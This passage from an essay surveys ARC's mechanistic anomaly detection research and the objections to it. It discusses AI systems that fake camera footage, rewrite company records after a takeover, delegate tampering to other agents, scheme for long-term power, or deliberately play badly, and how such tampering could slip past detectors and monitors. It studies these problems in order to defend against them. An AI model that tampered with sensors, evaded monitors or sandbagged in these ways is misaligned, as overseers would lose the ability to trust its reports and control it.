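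A reader suggested putting a tag with a secret code inside the diamond. The tag would continually prove its identity to a very fast camera, so a thief would have to extract or reroute the code between two frames to fool the camera. Christiano thought cryptography might protect sensors even against wildly superhuman attackers. But the hardware has to destroy its secret when someone interferes with it, so it still needs a sensor that can detect the interference.

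He had two larger worries. First, if a "reading" means whatever ends up in a company's database, an AI system that took over the company could rewrite the records afterwards, however good the cameras were. Second, if the most capable AI systems would all tamper given the chance, only the balance of physical power would stop them, and a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance.

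A less demanding approach is to make accidental tampering very unlikely. Suppose that one random plan in a billion protects the diamond and one in 10¹⁵ fakes the footage. A search that tries random plans until the footage looks good will choose a fake only about once in a million searches, even if nothing in the predictor distinguishes fakes from honest plans. A practical system would instead use a trained proposer to suggest plans. Christiano hoped that a proposer could suggest fakes much more often only by "trying" to, and that its processing would then distinguish them from honest plans.

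He saw this as the main obstacle. If a predictor can foresee good footage without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer may be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them either. The primality example is hard to adapt to this case. Someone who makes the Carmichael number 1,729 by multiplying 7, 13 and 19 knows it is composite, but someone who finds it by running the Fermat test on random numbers does not.

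The simple plan of building another agent to do the tampering seems to get around any amount of hardening, but Christiano did not think this ruled the approach out. If that agent can succeed only by tampering deliberately, he reasoned, its own processing should contain the distinction.

The last approach is to assume that a dangerous system "knows" it is tampering, and to check that assumption. Researchers would need a definition of knowledge, a detector for tampering the system knows about, and evidence that the system understands its situation well enough for the assumption to hold. For example, they might show that a predictor with a mechanical understanding of the vault cannot resemble the Fermat test, and monitor whether their predictor has that understanding. They could also track how hard it is to train a model to answer questions about the world, and treat any increase in difficulty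 as a warning.

Christiano called this approach a vague catch-all. If a system counts as knowing a fact only when an efficient procedure can extract it, the assumption is just his original conjecture restricted to tampering. Under a looser definition of knowing, a system might pass the check even though no detector could find its tampering.

### When a new mechanism is harmless

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, had the opposite worry. He thought detecting new mechanisms would not be enough, because harmless behaviour can be new too. He imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault, with no nanobots in any of its trusted examples. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi doubted that any definition of "the usual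 reason" would include this defence but exclude a forged video.

ARC had described a version of this problem in 2022, when it outlined how a detector might work. The developer picks a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that might involve unnoticed tampering. A partial explanation is "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. The detector flags a new case if some plausibly good explanation fails to cover it. Suppose that ε is 0.1%:

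| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Can a plausibly good explanation leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98% | No |
| Locked doors stop a thief | 1.99% | No |
| Someone tampers unnoticed | 0.01% | Yes |
| Nanobots defend it | 0% | Yes |

The detector flags tampering, as intended, but it flags the nanobot defence for the same reason.

ARC had partial answers. A system limited to familiar mechanisms might still find plans that no person could understand, as long as the diamond stays on camera for a familiar reason. When the danger is deceptive alignment, people might also be able to examine every unfamiliar case.

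ARC's researchers disagreed about how common false alarms would be. Matolcsi suspected a robber with a somewhat different drill might cause one, while others expected that only something more outlandish would. Matolcsi doubted the disagreement was meaningful while nobody had anything close to a working algorithm. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first of Matolcsi's posts on the subject, an ARC researcher named false alarms as one of the most worrying objections.

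### The fragility of tampering

ARC's main answer uses more than one sensor. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate weighs it. In the nanobot case, both readings look normal because the diamond is there, whereas a tamperer has to fake each one. ARC proposed looking for an explanation that accounts for each reading in the new case but for as little as possible of the agreement between them.

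For the nanobot defence, any such explanation has to include the step from the defence to the diamond being safe. It must already include the step from a safe diamond to matching readings, because that step explains the trusted cases, so it also explains why the readings match here. For tampering, an explanation can cover the faked camera image and the faked weight separately without explaining why they match, so the detector flags the case. In 2022, ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

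A later proposal applies a similar idea to plans. Suppose that a thief is coming and that the AI system carries out only half of its plan:

| Plan | Result of the whole plan | Result of half the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and bar the window | Both cameras show the diamond | The thief gets in, and both cameras show an empty stand |
| Let the thief in and fake the picture on both cameras | Both cameras show the diamond | One camera shows the diamond and the other an empty stand |

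If the predictor can forecast the results of partial plans, contradictory readings would be a sign of tampering. The best method in Roger and colleagues' experiments used a similar clue by learning from cases where the measurements disagreed.

Matolcsi called the proposal clever but had four objections. The most basic was that nobody knew how to carry it out in a principled way or how it related to ARC's explanations. If plans were in English, one could delete half the sentences and rerun the predictor. If they were in a code people cannot read, one could make cruder deletions or add noise to the AI system's internal values. He thought such experiments very promising, but they don't seem to need ARC's theory.

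He also noted that the number of partial plans grows exponentially, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion of them. This worried him less, because he expected some efficient search would probably work.

The problem is harder if the AI system hires people to fake the pictures. Carrying out half of the hiring plan will probably lead to a complete forgery or to none, so the readings never conflict. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC's answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the step in which the hired people fake the second picture. He could not see how this would work. The explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts, such as gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether deleting such a fact would make the predicted footage inconsistent.

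The explanation might not contain the step that needs deleting. People can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job, without knowing where the food comes from. Similarly, an explanation based only on a competent agent wanting the cameras to show a diamond applies whether the agent protects the diamond or fakes the camera footage.

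Christiano replied in 2026 that if an AI system builds another one, neither people nor the first system can be sure that the new one is aligned. He said ARC could offer AI systems that do research the same techniques it offers human researchers, but could not promise that all future systems would be aligned. That is a reasonable limit on ARC's aims, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the first system chose to delegate the tampering.

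Matolcsi's last objection is that the detector can flag an honest plan when a robber also tries to tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI system protects the diamond and all the cameras. Deleting half of its actions lets the robber tamper with half of the cameras, so the readings conflict and the detector flags the plan. Matolcsi reported that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. A false alarm is less dangerous than a missed forgery, but this one would happen during a sophisticated robbery, when the owner most needs the system to act.

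### When a betrayal has the usual reason

A detector could also miss a betrayal because the mechanism behind it is not new. Matolcsi argued that a scheming, or deceptively aligned, model may help its users and later betray them for the same reason, which is that it always takes whatever action best serves its long-term power. Defining the usual reason narrowly would cause many false alarms, but a broad definition might include the betrayal. The model may also have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed.

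ARC's best reply is that one goal can work through different mechanisms. It imagined a video-prediction model whose goal is to produce paperclips. In training, the model always concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its outputs vary only with its beliefs about the videos. Once it decides to help a robot rebellion, its outputs also vary with what would help the rebellion. An explanation of how the outputs varied in training would not cover this added variation.

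This reply works if the explanation starts from the decision to be accurate, without explaining why it was made. But ARC now wants a complete explanation, which would include the reasoning behind that decision and might then cover the betrayal too.

Christiano has since described an approach that doesn't require anyone to define the usual reason. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that an explanation of a chess program would never include a statement that the program was not trying to win. But people could use the explanation to estimate the program's chance of winning, and that estimate would be lower in games where it was not trying. Similarly, an estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

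This is a strong answer for betrayals that leave evidence, but not for a perfect fake. Christiano suggested also asking what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thought reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but called this "far from bulletproof". Researchers would eventually have to refer to the causes of their observations as well as the observations, which is the problem mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to solve.

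Another commenter argued that nothing inside a model can determine which differences matter, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the context and the consequences. This is a serious difficulty for vague instructions, but less so for the vault example because, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, people understand what it means for a camera not to show what is really in the room.

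### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often worked on a simpler problem with a clear definition of an anomaly. A trusted model, T, gives the right answers but is very slow because it reasons at length. Developers train a faster model, U, to give the same answers, but U might be scheming and stop giving them once people rely on it. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes, without running T.

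This could be possible because U normally computes the right answer, which might still be readable inside U when U outputs something else. According to Matolcsi, ARC thought it would have to solve this problem to make mechanistic anomaly detection work in general.

Matolcsi agreed that T makes the question precise but could not see how T helps answer it. The rough plan was to match parts of U with parts of T that play the same role. In his counterexample, U is a very good chess program and T is minimax, a method that finds the best move by checking every possible continuation. If each position has about 35 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead means checking about 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences. U often picks the same move as minimax, but Matolcsi could not imagine which values in U's network would correspond to parts of that search. Without such a match, the plan provides no way to detect when U deliberately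 plays badly.

He was almost as pessimistic about more realistic cases, in which U might answer in a single pass through its network while T reasons step by step, searches the web or consults people. An explanation of why they usually agree would then have to include facts about the web and people, which nobody can derive from the two networks alone.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a related plan in which one model, T, checks whether the actions of another model, U, would be catastrophic. Researchers would treat the two as a single model and explain why it rarely reports a catastrophe. Working backwards through T might then show which parts of U matter, but Matolcsi knew of no method for this.

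Christiano's 2026 comments suggest an answer to the chess example, though he was not responding to it directly. The estimate of a chess program's chance of winning should fall if the program is about to play badly on purpose, and one could make that estimate without matching the program to minimax. Outside tools would be covered by the facts about data that ARC takes as given, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct results.

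None of this works yet, and Christiano expected a chess program to be about as hard to explain as a language model. Chess is easier than the vault in one important way, because anyone can see from the board who has won. If T judges the vault's plans only by their predicted footage, it will approve a plan that forges the footage perfectly, and so will a detector that always agrees with T.
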